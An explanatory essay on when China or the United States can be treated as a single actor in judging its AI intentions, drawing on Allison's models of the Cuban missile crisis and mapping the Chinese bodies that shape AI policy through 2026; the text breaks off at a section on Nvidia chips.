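# Treating China or the United States as a single actor when judging its intentions for AI

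## What it means to treat a state as a single actor

Sentences such as "China is racing to AGI" and "Washington wants to dominate AI" are typical of writing on AI policy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that would match people across most mental work, though definitions vary.) Both claims rely on what scholars of international relations call a unitary or single-actor model, which explains a state's behaviour as the choice of one decision-maker with one set of aims. Most people who talk about foreign affairs reason this way most of the time, usually without noticing.

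A writer who uses the Chinese version could mean any of several things. Xi Jinping, the country's top leader, may have made AGI a national goal. A ministry may have funded large models for a more ordinary purpose, such as factory automation. The army may want AI for its command systems and care little about general intelligence. A company such as DeepSeek may have told its engineers to aim for AGI, or the head of one laboratory may believe in AGI while colleagues do not. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence. For example, an interview with a company's founder is good evidence of the company's aims but weak evidence of the army's.

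### Intention, capability and policy

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, defined a state's intentions as the "ways in which the state feels it will act" across a wide range of future situations. He added that these are seldom worked-out plans, and that an actor may not know what it would do. The definition is useful because it is conditional, but it leaves open whose feeling counts as the state's, which is the difficulty here. If the state is not treated as a person, an intention is what a particular actor plans to do under given conditions. A capability is what that actor is able to do. A policy is a course that a government has formally adopted in laws, budgets and orders.

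A state's capabilities, policies and intentions can change separately. For example, a government might have no wish to attack a rival's power grid when a company on its territory trains a model that finds software flaws far better than the last one did. The country's capability has jumped, but no official has changed their mind. The next year, the finance ministry cuts a subsidy for new chip factories to close a budget gap. This changes policy, but not the leader's aims or the existing stock of chips. Then, after an alarming briefing, the leader privately resolves to halt the largest training runs if the rival will do the same. This change of intention is perhaps the most important of the three changes, but an outsider who counts chips and reads decrees would not detect it.

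### Allison's three models

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, developed the best-known tools for critically analyzing single-actor accounts. He first published them in 1969 and applied them to the Cuban missile crisis. The second edition of his later book, *Essence of Decision* (Allison and Zelikow, 1999), sets out three models.

- Model I is the rational actor. The analyst treats a government as one chooser and explains an act by finding the goal that would make it sensible.
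- Model II is organisational process, or organisational behaviour in the later edition. Here the act is the output of large organisations following their routines. Leaders can set a routine going and adjust it at the edges, but most of the detail comes from procedures that existed beforehand.
- Model III is governmental politics. The act results from bargaining among people with different jobs, different stakes and unequal power, and it may be something that none of them would have chosen.

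Allison compared a state's actions to a chess game watched on a screen. A viewer would assume that each side has one player. After enough odd moves, the viewer might wonder whether several clubs are each moving their own pieces by rote, or whether a committee is arguing over every turn. The political scientists Bendor and Hammond examined the logic of Allison's models in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992) and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. The models are still hard to replace as three sets of questions about the same event.

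### One shootdown, three readings

In October 1962 American reconnaissance found that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and began bargaining with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. On 27 October a Soviet surface-to-air missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the island and killed its pilot, Major Rudolph Anderson.

Model I explains an action by what the government stood to gain, and that Saturday the Soviet government had an apparent motive. On Friday Khrushchev had privately offered to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. On Saturday he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. Llewellyn Thompson, the adviser in the room who knew the Soviets best, judged that they had "upped the price, and they've upped the action". One State Department official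 reasoned that a Cuban gun crew might fire without discipline, but a Soviet crew at a missile site would not fire by accident. On this reading, Khrushchev had chosen to escalate and more would come. The inference mattered because American commanders already had orders for an air strike on the site responsible if a U-2 was shot down. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, proposed a strike at dawn, but Kennedy held back.

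An analyst using Model II would look at the rules under which the missile crews worked. Their standing orders, as Allison and Zelikow reconstruct them, were to fire only if attacked. That explains why the Soviet air defences did nothing on 14 October when they observed a U-2 flying over the missile sites, although Khrushchev had reportedly wanted them in place first so that they could stop such flights. By the 27th, however, Soviet troops had orders to prepare for combat, field commanders had authority to fire in the event of an American attack, and Cuban gunners were already shooting at low-flying planes. Under those rules, a crew that took the U-2 for part of an attack would fire. The shootdown is therefore evidence about the firing rules but hardly any evidence about Khrushchev's aims. Whatever he wanted, the analyst would expect more shootdowns under the same conditions until somebody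 rewrote the orders.

Allison and Zelikow tell the story in their Model III chapter. Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, wanted American planes shot down and had told the Soviet ambassador, who cabled this to his superiors. Khrushchev sent word that Castro should rescind his order, but only on the 27th, which was too late. The Soviet air-defence officers could not reach their commander, General Issa Pliyev, and had little time. They probably believed that their superiors knew what was coming and had acquiesced, so they interpreted their instructions liberally to help their Cuban comrades. On this account, Castro meant to defend his airspace, the officers meant to stand by an ally and Khrushchev meant to avoid a clash, and none of these was "the Soviet" intention.

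Officials can also supply a purpose after the event. On the morning of 28 October the Soviet defence minister, Malinovsky (1962), reported to Khrushchev that two missiles of the 507th Anti-Aircraft Missile Regiment had destroyed the plane so that the Americans would not get its photographs. An American who intercepted that note would have taken it as proof of a deliberate policy. Because the note named a Soviet regiment, it also fits poorly with one detail in Allison and Zelikow, who hold that Khrushchev did not grasp for some time that Soviet officers had fired. They point to a message of the same day in which he told Castro "you shot down" the plane. Khrushchev may not have read the note before he wrote to Castro, or he may have preferred to blame the Cubans.

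Soviet air defences held their fire on 14 October, when Khrushchev would probably have liked them to shoot, and fired on 27 October, when he wanted calm. Political scientists use the term "agent slack" for the gap between what a leader orders and what subordinates do. Strictly, only the second case fits, because officers stretched an order on the 27th. On the 14th they obeyed their written orders, but those orders didn't match what Khrushchev probably wanted.

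Kennedy's government was also divided. By 20 October his advisers had split over what should accompany a blockade. McNamara wanted negotiation. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, wanted an ultimatum backed by the threat of an air strike, and the Treasury secretary, the head of the CIA and Thompson, a career diplomat, agreed with him. These groups were factions. A faction is a group inside a state that shares an aim or interest on a question and tries to move policy towards it, whether or not it is organised. The factions cut across departments and did not last. McNamara, who proposed the dawn strike on the 27th, had led the case for negotiating a week before.

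Kennedy also faced a veto player, a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. NATO had decided to station the missiles in Turkey, so it would have to agree to remove them, and Kennedy became convinced that he could not get that agreement quickly enough.

### Perceived centralization

The first reading of the shootdown reflects a habit that Jervis called the perception of centralization in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. He argued that observers see more planning and coordination in a rival's behaviour than there is, and less in their own. His ninth hypothesis from 1968, as given in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, was already that states tend to exaggerate how centralised, disciplined and coordinated others are.

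There were examples on both sides of the missile crisis. On 26 October the KGB's chief officer in Washington approached an American journalist with terms similar to those in Khrushchev's letter of the same day. American officials took the similarity as confirmation that Khrushchev was ready to make a deal. According to Allison and Zelikow, it was a coincidence, and the KGB officer apparently had no instructions. That morning Khrushchev had received a KGB report that an American attack on Cuba was "prepared to the last detail". The report was based on a newspaper reporter's personal opinion, given over drinks at the National Press Club.

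The Soviet missile sites misled people in the same way. The crews had never camouflaged a construction site at home, had no routine for doing so, and had a deadline in early November. They barely camouflaged the sites, and some analysts concluded that Soviet leaders must have wanted the Americans to find them. The crews also left the launchers unhardened against attack, as at every earlier Soviet missile site. A strategist could read that as a sign of plans to strike first, since launchers that cannot survive an attack are of little use for retaliation.

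Officials see their own government's quarrels every day but see only the finished acts of a rival, so the rival looks more unified. Expectations reinforce this impression. Jervis argued that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when it is ambiguous. He did not think this irrational, because nobody can interpret a fact without some theory. An analyst who already believes in a Chinese or American master plan will find that most ambiguous events fit it.

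The subtler reading, which looks for divisions inside a government, can also be wrong. When the harsher Saturday letter arrived, Kennedy's advisers wondered whether Khrushchev's colleagues had overruled him. Allison would recommend asking that, but Khrushchev had proposed the new terms himself. Jervis also stressed that anyone judging another state's intentions must allow for deception, and a government that wants to disown a deliberate act can blame a subordinate. Allison and Zelikow concede that new evidence proved some explanations in the first edition incorrect. They could work out much of what happened only with secret tapes and Soviet files that became available over several decades, and nobody judging AI decisions today has comparable material.

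### Why AI strains the model

The missiles of 1962 belonged to governments and were handled by their armed forces, but much of the leading AI capability belongs to frontier firms, companies that train models at or near the most capable level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American examples, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese ones. Their managers decide how large a model to train and when to release it, and their reasons include revenue, prestige and the wish to beat a domestic competitor. A country's AI capability can therefore advance sharply because of a commercial rivalry that no official planned.

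Seeing the AI systems a country builds or buys also tells an observer much less about what anyone there means to do with them than seeing a missile does. A nuclear missile on a launcher in Cuba had few innocent explanations, but a data centre has many, and the same model can draft invoices and look for weaknesses in a military network.

In both countries, several government bodies share authority over AI. In the United States, the Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips, the Defense Department buys models, and Congress can pass laws on both. In China, the Cyberspace Administration regulates chatbots offered to the public, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry that makes them. An official whose job is to contain a technology will describe their country's AI intentions quite differently from one whose job is to spread it, though both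 may be sincere.

Leaders still matter, because a government can license, subsidise or commandeer a company. Where leaders have done so, the single-actor model regains much of its usefulness. Whether they have needs to be checked case by case.

### Four questions, in order

Anyone judging a state's intentions for AI, or checking someone else's judgment, needs to answer four questions in order, because each answer determines what counts as evidence for the next.

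1. Which decision is at issue? "Racing to AGI" is not a decision. Whether to fund a larger computing cluster is one, and so is whether to put a model into a command system or admit foreign inspectors.
2. Who controls that decision? This means the people who can start it and the veto players who can stop it, and organisation charts are a poor guide to either. On 24 October 1962 Khrushchev apparently reversed a ruling of the Presidium, the top Soviet leadership body, on the ships carrying missiles to Cuba. The next day he spoke to its members as if the ships were still on their way. In a negotiation the answer also determines the win-set, all the agreements that the people whose consent is necessary would accept at home.
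3. What do those people want, and under what conditions would they act? Evidence about anybody else's wishes is beside the point, however quotable. The best evidence is a costly signal, a statement or act that an actor with hostile aims would find expensive to make.
4. How well do subordinates carry out orders? Here the analyst needs to know what the written orders contain, who can reach whom in a hurry, and whether bad news travels upwards. By 18 October 1962 Pliyev suspected that the Americans had discovered the missiles. Leaders in the Kremlin did not begin to worry seriously about it until the 22nd, when they heard on the news that Kennedy was about to speak on television.

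## When the single-actor simplification is good enough

Nobody can ask all four questions about every decision a foreign government makes, and for many decisions asking them would not change the judgment. Even Allison, the best-known critic of the single-actor model, called it "a useful shorthand for understanding problems of policy". *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025) uses the passage containing that remark as its epigraph. The model's defenders argue that it is often the better explanation.

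### The case for one actor

An account with one actor and a stated goal needs little information, which helps when the government is secretive. It is also easy to prove wrong. Suppose an analyst writes in January that Beijing's overriding aim is to end its dependence on foreign chips. If Chinese officials then spend the year approving large purchases of foreign chips while comparable domestic ones sit unsold, the analyst was mistaken. An analyst who explains policy by factions can usually account for either outcome by deciding afterwards which faction won. Bendor and Hammond make this complaint about Allison's Model III, the bargaining model. It includes so many variables, even officials' personalities and their obligations to outside groups, that they struggled to find anything it left out. The single-actor account is easier to prove wrong only if the analyst writes down the goal before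 seeing what the government does.

Bendor and Hammond also argue that Allison never gave the single-actor model a fair test. In his version, the government knows what each option will lead to, and the model leaves out how a rival might respond. In a better model, a single actor can pursue several goals, be unsure of the facts, and bluff. It can also look inconsistent, as in their example where the United States chooses between close and casual inspection of Cuba while the Soviet Union chooses whether to install missiles. The United States scores 1 if it inspects closely and there are missiles, 2 if it inspects casually and there are none, and −1 otherwise. The Soviet Union wants to install missiles only if the inspection is casual.

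No pair of fixed choices is stable here, because one side would always want to change its move once it knew the other's. The only stable arrangement is for each side to choose at random with set odds. With these numbers, the Soviet Union installs missiles with probability 0.6. At that rate the United States expects a score of 0.2 from either kind of inspection, so it gains nothing by favouring one. An American who saw missiles installed one year but not the next might infer a power struggle in the Kremlin, even if a single leader had made both choices at random to stay unpredictable.

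In *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, Stephen Krasner (1972) defended the single-actor simplification by pointing to the leader's power. An American president appoints the heads of the big departments, can dismiss them, decides who gets a hearing and can move a task from one agency to another, so officials fight over policy largely on terms the president has set. Krasner also doubted that officials simply speak for their departments. In the Vietnam debates of 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defence urged diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the military. Organisational routine also cannot explain a sudden change of course such as Richard Nixon's visit to China.

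Krasner tested the argument on the discovery of the Cuban missiles. Allison had written that the U-2 flight that found them was delayed for ten days, from 4 to 14 October 1962, because the CIA and the Air Force quarrelled over who would fly the planes. Krasner pointed out that a plane had set off on 9 October and turned back with engine failure, and that bad weather then caused further delay, so the quarrel accounts for five days at most. Flights over western Cuba had stopped in September because the committee in charge feared losing a plane, which would have embarrassed Kennedy while he was publicly defending a patient policy towards Cuba. On this evidence, the officials were serving the president's wishes more than their own agencies' interests. Bendor and Hammond add that Allison gives no evidence that Kennedy preferred any option to the blockade he chose, which is a problem for Model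 III.

Another argument for treating a state as a single actor doesn't depend on who leads it. Clayton's *Allison's Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis* summarises the theorist Kenneth Waltz's view that states are the main actors in world politics and put survival first. If that is right, competition will push any government in roughly the same direction over the years. A government that sees a rival's armed forces gain from AI will probably want AI for its own, whichever ministry wins the budget argument. This reasoning works better for broad directions than for particular decisions, because a government intent on survival could either race to build a dangerous system or sign a treaty against it.

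Outside pressure can also change a country's factions. In *Second Image Reversed*, Gourevitch studied how international politics shapes domestic politics, when most scholars of foreign policy had studied the reverse. A ban on chip exports, for example, might strengthen officials in the target country who had already argued for self-reliance. An analyst who treats their strength as fixed would miss this effect.

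Splitting the state into parts moves the single-actor assumption down a level. An analyst who replaces "China" with "the Ministry of Industry" is now treating the ministry as a single actor, though ministries have factions too. Clayton notes that Allison and his co-author Morton Halperin gave senior officials one main interest, the health of their organisation, much as Waltz gave states an interest in survival. Analysts therefore need some reason to stop splitting at a particular level.

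### Where a leader's control runs out

Krasner conceded the most ground on how a leader's decisions are carried out. During the missile crisis, Kennedy personally ordered the Navy to pull the blockade line in from 800 miles to 500 to give Khrushchev more time, but the Navy did not promptly comply. It was also forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before Kennedy and his advisers knew of any contact with them. Kennedy was giving the crisis virtually all his time, so a leader with many other problems should expect to have less control.

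Krasner allowed a second exception, for decisions made in a hurry. The Air Force had classified the Soviet missiles as mobile and would not promise that a limited air strike would destroy them all, so the strike looked unworkable in the first week, when Kennedy chose the blockade. The following week, civilian experts found that the missiles were not mobile. Krasner thought Kennedy had other reasons to avoid a strike, but accepted that a president short of time may have to choose from the options officials present.

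He held firm on ordinary policy, arguing that agencies act independently only when the president is not paying attention, and that what presidents attend to depends on their values. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, since a leader who neglects an issue is responsible for the neglect. It is less useful for prediction, because a leader can follow only a few AI decisions closely and others decide the rest. The argument is also hard to refute, because any independent act by an agency can count as proof that the president wasn't paying attention.

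The single-actor simplification holds up better when a leader is paying attention to an issue and has a clear preference about it. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study in which the political scientist Wilfrid Kohl tested several models of how presidents and subordinates interact. Kohl found that bureaucratic politics flourished mostly when the president and his closest aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference about it. An analyst can look for that attention in the meetings a leader chairs, the deadlines they set and the people they appoint to the job.

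Subordinates can resist even an attentive president, Bendor and Hammond note, if they have allies outside the executive branch, above all in Congress, or if they know more about the subject. Their knowledge gives them the most influence when the president does not realise how much he is missing, which is a real danger with a subject as technical as AI. Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, adds that leaders' ability to monitor their advisers depends on their own experience of foreign policy, so two presidents with the same legal powers may have quite different amounts of control.

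Open quarrels among officials are weaker evidence of division than they seem. Two officials may both want their country to stay ahead in AI and still disagree about whether an export ban would slow the rival down or spur it on. Bendor and Hammond distinguish such disputes over beliefs from disputes over goals. People who share a goal have reason to persuade each other, and new evidence could end their argument. If their goals differ, they have to bargain, and better evidence about chips won't reconcile them. An outsider who hears only that a meeting was heated cannot tell which kind of dispute took place.

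### Groups and individuals in the laboratory

If groups reason very differently from individuals, then what psychologists know about individuals is a poor guide to governments. Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large group experiments to find out. They studied tendencies that earlier researchers had linked to aggressive foreign policy:

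- Reactive devaluation is marking down an offer because an adversary made it.
- The intentionality bias is a readiness to see harm as deliberate.
- Risk-seeking over losses is preferring a gamble to a certain loss, as when a leader escalates a failing war.

The researchers studied hierarchical groups and groups whose members decided as equals. Groups were just as susceptible to the biases as individuals, and neither structure significantly reduced them. Diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones and slightly more prone to dissension. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Joshua Kertzer applied the result to Ukraine. Vladimir Putin seemed willing to take greater military risks because the invasion had gone worse than he expected, and Kertzer thought group deliberation was unlikely to restrain him.

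The result gives the single-actor model some support. An analyst who fears that a leadership will mistake an accident for an attack has the same reason to worry whether one person decides or ten. However, the result doesn't support the assumption that the single actor is rational. It also covers only certain biases, and people in an experiment have no ministry or career to protect. Kertzer and colleagues tested whether groups think more clearly than individuals, not whose wishes prevail when the members want different things.

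Kim and colleagues tested how the method of deciding matters. In their game, a threatened country knows whether it is strong or weak and chooses whether to resist. If it resists, the country that made the threat must fight or back down without knowing its opponent's strength. Participants played either alone or in teams of five. Some teams used majority rule and fought if at least three members voted to fight, while others fought unless all five voted against it.

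The voting rule could greatly affect how often a team fights. Suppose each of five members independently votes to fight with probability 0.3. The team would fight about 16 per cent of the time if a majority had to agree, but about 83 per cent of the time if one vote were enough. Real players adjust their votes to the rule, so the actual gap may be smaller, but Kim and colleagues did find significantly different outcomes under the two rules. The members of each team shared the same interest in winning, so the difference did not depend on factions.

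Teams also chose the best reply to their opponents' actual behaviour more often than individuals did. But neither behaved much like the perfectly rational single actor of the standard theory, whose predictions fitted the data worse than coin tosses. The experiment's more useful lesson for anyone studying a government is to ask whether one member of a group can commit the rest.

### False unity and false division

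An analyst can make two opposite mistakes. One is false unity, which means blaming a whole state for what one group in it did. American advisers came close to this in 1962 when they read the shooting down of a U-2 over Cuba as Khrushchev's decision to escalate. A Soviet officer who thought Kennedy had personally decided that the American Navy should pursue submarines would have made the same mistake. The usual sign of false unity is that the act itself is the only evidence of the leader's intention. Nobody can point to an order, and the timing may even damage the leader's known aims. The injured side may then retaliate against people who did not choose the act and may not know about it.

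False division means excusing a settled policy as the work of hardliners. Some Western leaders made this mistake about Joseph Stalin at the end of the Second World War. Stalin had told them that he had to defer to his colleagues, and according to Resis (1988), in *Stalin, the Politburo, and the Onset of the Cold War, 1945-1946*, this pretence partly deceived them. President Truman surmised that Stalin was a prisoner of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, while Winston Churchill suspected that he was a prisoner of his marshals. Truman later recalled, in a remark quoted by Time magazine, that at the Potsdam conference of 1945 he had thought Stalin would keep his agreements but had "a Politburo on his hands".

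Resis sees little excuse for the belief that the Politburo constrained Stalin. Stalin had destroyed much of the party's leadership in the Great Terror of 1936–38, and his power over the survivors was absolute. Politburo members did express different views. In September 1945 Stalin implied that hostile capitalist states no longer encircled the Soviet Union, but in February 1946 the Politburo member Lazar Kaganovich told voters in Tashkent that they still did. Resis also finds two members disagreeing in public about the prospects for peace over the next five years. But members who disagreed with Stalin could not block his decisions. A Western government that offered Stalin a concession to help him against the Politburo would have rewarded the man who made the policy.

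Krasner found the same excuse in accounts of American policy. Some writers described Vietnam as a war that no president had wanted and that the government "machine" had produced. He warned that leaders may like to seem "ineffectual rather than evil". A claim that a government is divided deserves suspicion when the leader is its main source, or when the policy stays the same after the supposed hardliners leave office.

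### A rule for splitting a state

An analyst can guard against both errors by splitting a state into groups only where all three of these conditions hold.

1. The groups want different things on the decision at hand. What counts is what each would do in the circumstances. The Soviet missile crew and Khrushchev both wanted to protect the Soviet position in Cuba, but the crew would fire on a plane and he would not.
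2. At least one group can act alone, or can block the others alone. Stalin's Politburo fails this test, although its members disagreed.
3. The difference would change the choice of the person asking. If it would not, the division may interest a historian, but the simpler account will do.

Suppose a diplomat from a third country wants to know whether the Chinese or the American leader will sign a treaty limiting the largest AI training runs. The diplomat can treat each state as one actor and study its leader. Officials in both capitals probably disagree about the treaty, but none of them can sign in the leader's place or stop a determined leader from signing. This is true in Washington and, given how concentrated power is under Xi Jinping, in Beijing too.

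To judge whether the treaty will take effect, though, the diplomat has to count votes in the Senate, because two-thirds of the senators voting must approve an American treaty before the president can ratify it. The Chinese legislature also has a formal role in ratification, so the diplomat should ask whether it could in practice refuse the leader.

The single-actor simplification is not good enough when a company releases model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once the weights are published, anyone can copy them and the release cannot be undone. The company may want customers and prestige while security officials would rather keep the model in the country. Unless the government requires permission and enforces the requirement, an American or Chinese company can act alone.

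Whether the third condition holds depends on who is asking. A bank's head of security, who must defend against a model that finds software flaws, has the same work to do whoever decided to release it, and so can treat the state as a single actor. A foreign minister considering a protest cannot, because protesting to the other government makes sense only if that government chose the release or could have prevented it.

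A leader can decide by order whether the armed forces may use AI to select targets at all, and if the leader has taken an interest in that decision, the single-actor model is usually good enough. The model is less reliable for individual strikes. A commander with authority to fire may accept an AI-selected target to protect the unit when the leader wants calm. The commander can act within minutes, and a government deciding whether to retaliate would choose differently if it knew that the leader had not ordered the strike. Before it responds, that government needs to find out who had authority to fire and what their orders allowed.

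## Who decides on AI in the Chinese leadership and ministries

On 17 November 2026, China's foreign and commerce ministries both condemned an American rule requiring export licences for advanced AI chips going to companies in five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. American officials imposed the requirement because they saw a high risk that the chips would end up in China. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

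That summer, a third body had been rationing American chips. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, was deciding case by case which companies could import Nvidia's. An outsider who read only the other two bodies' statements could take them as proof that China wants more American chips. The ministries that speak for China abroad often have little say over the decision in question. Anyone judging Chinese intentions needs to know which body controls each decision and whether the top leaders have taken it over.

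### Fragmented authoritarianism and centralisation under Xi

The best-known account of how Chinese officials share power is *Policy Making in China* (1988), by the American political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg. It examines energy decisions, including the Three Gorges dam and offshore oil. Below the top leaders, many ministries and provinces held equal rank and could not give each other binding orders. The backers of a dam had to bargain with everyone whose cooperation they needed, so one unwilling province could delay them for years. If bargaining failed, the dispute went up to leaders who could impose a decision.

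Lieberthal called this system "fragmented authoritarianism" in a 1992 volume. He acknowledged that bargaining might be less common in areas such as propaganda and the army than in economic policy. In 2009 Andrew Mertha revised the model after studying disputes over hydropower. He argued that journalists, campaigners and officials outside the formal policy process had learned to influence that process.

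In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI that required developers to ensure all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which was practically impossible. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how scholars then held roundtables and published suggested changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final rules, issued in July, were softer.

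Agencies also compete for authority. In 2023 a new data agency under the NDRC took some of the CAC's powers over data. Its first director came from the CAC, perhaps as a compromise, Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* In 2024 several agencies wanted control of a planned AI safety institute, and officials settled on an association of existing institutions instead.

The opposing view is that Xi Jinping has moved the important decisions into Communist Party bodies that he or his close colleagues run. In 2018 the party turned several of its informal "leading small groups" into permanent commissions. The Cyberspace Administration of China serves as the office of one of them, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Xi used to chair that commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, does now. In 2023 the party put science policy under another commission, and the Ministry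 of Science and Technology became its office. Leaders can also act quickly against powerful interests. During the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020, they wiped out much of the for-profit tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars.

These accounts are compatible because they describe different stages of a decision. The party commissions give Xi a way to settle almost any dispute between ministries. But the existence of a commission doesn't show how often its members take up disputes, and when they don't, the ministries still have to bargain. Much depends on what Xi pays attention to, as it does with American presidents.

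Xi may even prefer the fragmentation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes Chinese AI governance as "fragmented by design". On this account, Xi has balanced senior leaders' portfolios since the 2022 party congress so that no one below him controls all AI policy. For instance, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang formally oversees the NDRC, but its head is a protégé of another vice premier, He Lifeng, who used to run the commission. Dividing authority this way leaves Xi to settle disputes. However, overlapping portfolios could also result from bargains among senior politicians, and an organisation chart can't show which explanation is right.

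### What each body controls

The Politburo and its Standing Committee, the party's top leadership, set policy direction. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns it into national plans. Sheehan notes that almost all binding rules on AI come from lower-level bodies, including the ministries, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission. Senior leaders give political direction and approval but rarely write the detailed requirements. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* covers spending, from national funds to city subsidies. The army and the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, have their own roles in AI outside this civilian system.

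| Body | Main power over AI | Usual concern | A dated act | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo and party commissions | Set priorities and settle disputes between ministries | Party control, security and growth together | 2023: put science policy under a party commission | Sheehan |
| State Council | Issues national development plans | Spreading AI through the economy | August 2025: published the AI Plus plan | American Affairs |
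| NDRC | Coordinates AI policy and plans computing infrastructure | Growth and self-reliance | 2022: launched a national network of computing hubs | American Affairs |
| CAC | Registers and tests AI services offered to the public | Political content and data security | March 2022: regulated recommendation algorithms | Singer and Sheehan |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Sets industrial policy and technical standards | AI in factories, and domestic suppliers | January 2026: issued a plan for AI in manufacturing | American Affairs |
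| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Funds research and advises leaders on science | Long-term scientific strength | 2017: began carrying out the first national AI plan | Singer and Sheehan |
| Ministry of Commerce | Runs export controls and trade retaliation | Foreign pressure on Chinese companies | November 2026: threatened countermeasures over chips | Global Times |
| Ministry of Finance | Oversees a 60 billion yuan AI fund with MIIT | Getting provinces to match central money | Before the May 2026 summit with Trump: a vice minister reportedly helped set up AI talks | Sheehan |
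| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in AI diplomacy | Sovereignty and China's role in global rules | May 2024: led the Chinese delegation to AI talks in Geneva | Asia Society |

A government body's usual concern does not fully predict what it will work on. The CAC built its system of registration and testing mainly to control political content. Over the past two years or so, it and the technical bodies under it have also begun to address AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and loss of human control over AI. An analyst who assumes that the CAC cares only about censorship would misread its newer standards.

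A body's formal powers can also be a misleading guide to its influence. After ChatGPT appeared, the top leaders apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the government, but they never announced this. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group on AI, but could not confirm it. The order of signatures on a regulation is a better public clue, because it partly reflects each body's influence, according to Singer and Sheehan. The NDRC signed the 2023 generative AI rules second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies.

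Asia Society describes the foreign and commerce ministries as having less influence over AI. The foreign ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the bodies that run AI policy. The commerce ministry has real policy tools, but the NDRC can step in when a case involves strategic technology. No Chinese body has clearly been given the job of judging the risks of the most advanced models.

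### Local governments

Provinces and cities spend heavily on AI and compete for companies. Many cities give developers vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting computing power. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, has offered as much as $1.1 million. The city of Beijing refunds 40 per cent of the cost of Chinese-made computing power and 30 per cent of the cost of foreign computing power. According to American Affairs, local officials win promotion by showing results in sectors the central government favours.

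This makes local spending weak evidence of a new decision by the central leadership. A general slogan from the centre can lead to dozens of local programmes. Before the State Council published the detailed AI Plus plan, Singer and Sheehan described AI Plus as a "policy meme". Liaoning province still responded with a target of a 100 billion yuan AI industry by 2027. An observer who added up such targets might mistake what was mostly competition between provinces for a coordinated national push.

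Local officials also restrict companies. In 2025 the Zhejiang provincial authorities reportedly screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff.

### Growth and control, 2017 to 2026

Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in Chinese AI policy, in which leaders gave companies room to grow when they thought China was behind and tightened control when they felt strong. Until 2025 the economy reinforced this pattern, since fast growth made the economic harm of a crackdown look bearable.

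Growth was the priority of Chinese AI policy from 2017 to early 2020. The State Council set a goal for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led the work, and officials imposed few rules. Chinese start-ups received 48 per cent of global equity investment in AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11 per cent in 2016.

By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the party thought the country had largely caught up. Control then became the priority. Regulators suspended the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) became the leading AI regulator and told platforms to spread "positive energy".

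The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 undid that confidence. A month earlier, the United States had restricted chip exports to China. China's economy grew by only 3.1 per cent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent the following June. The leadership gave the NDRC a larger role and put off a comprehensive AI law. Companies registered 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

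In early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model showed that Chinese developers could compete near the frontier, but China's economy was still weak. The two conditions pushed in opposite directions for the first time since 2017. In July, Singer and Sheehan declined to predict which would prevail.

The main documents since then favour growth. The AI Plus plan of August 2025 set a target of 70 per cent integration of AI into six key areas by 2027, and 90 per cent by 2030. In its January 2026 plan, MIIT called for a thousand industrial AI agents by 2027. In March 2026 the national legislature approved the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which mentions AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as the 2021 plan did. These numbers show what the drafters want officials to work on, but they are weak evidence of how strictly the CAC enforces its rules.

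Controls also remained in place. The CAC kept its registration system throughout, rules requiring labels on AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. Content control seems to have been fairly constant since about 2020, while officials' willingness to burden companies for other reasons has risen and fallen.

The cycle is a useful summary of the period but unreliable for prediction. It rests on three turning points that Singer and Sheehan explained after the event, and they infer the leaders' confidence partly from the policy it is meant to explain. The cycle also treats the party as close to a single actor. This fits the fact that the lead agency changed as the leaders' priorities changed. But Singer and Sheehan also describe the CAC working its own way to the front of a fiercely competitive bureaucracy, so its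 rise may not have been only the leaders' choice.

### The H20 and H200 chips

Most of these bodies were involved in the handling of two Nvidia chips in 2025 and 2026. The H20 was a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. The H200 is roughly six times as powerful.

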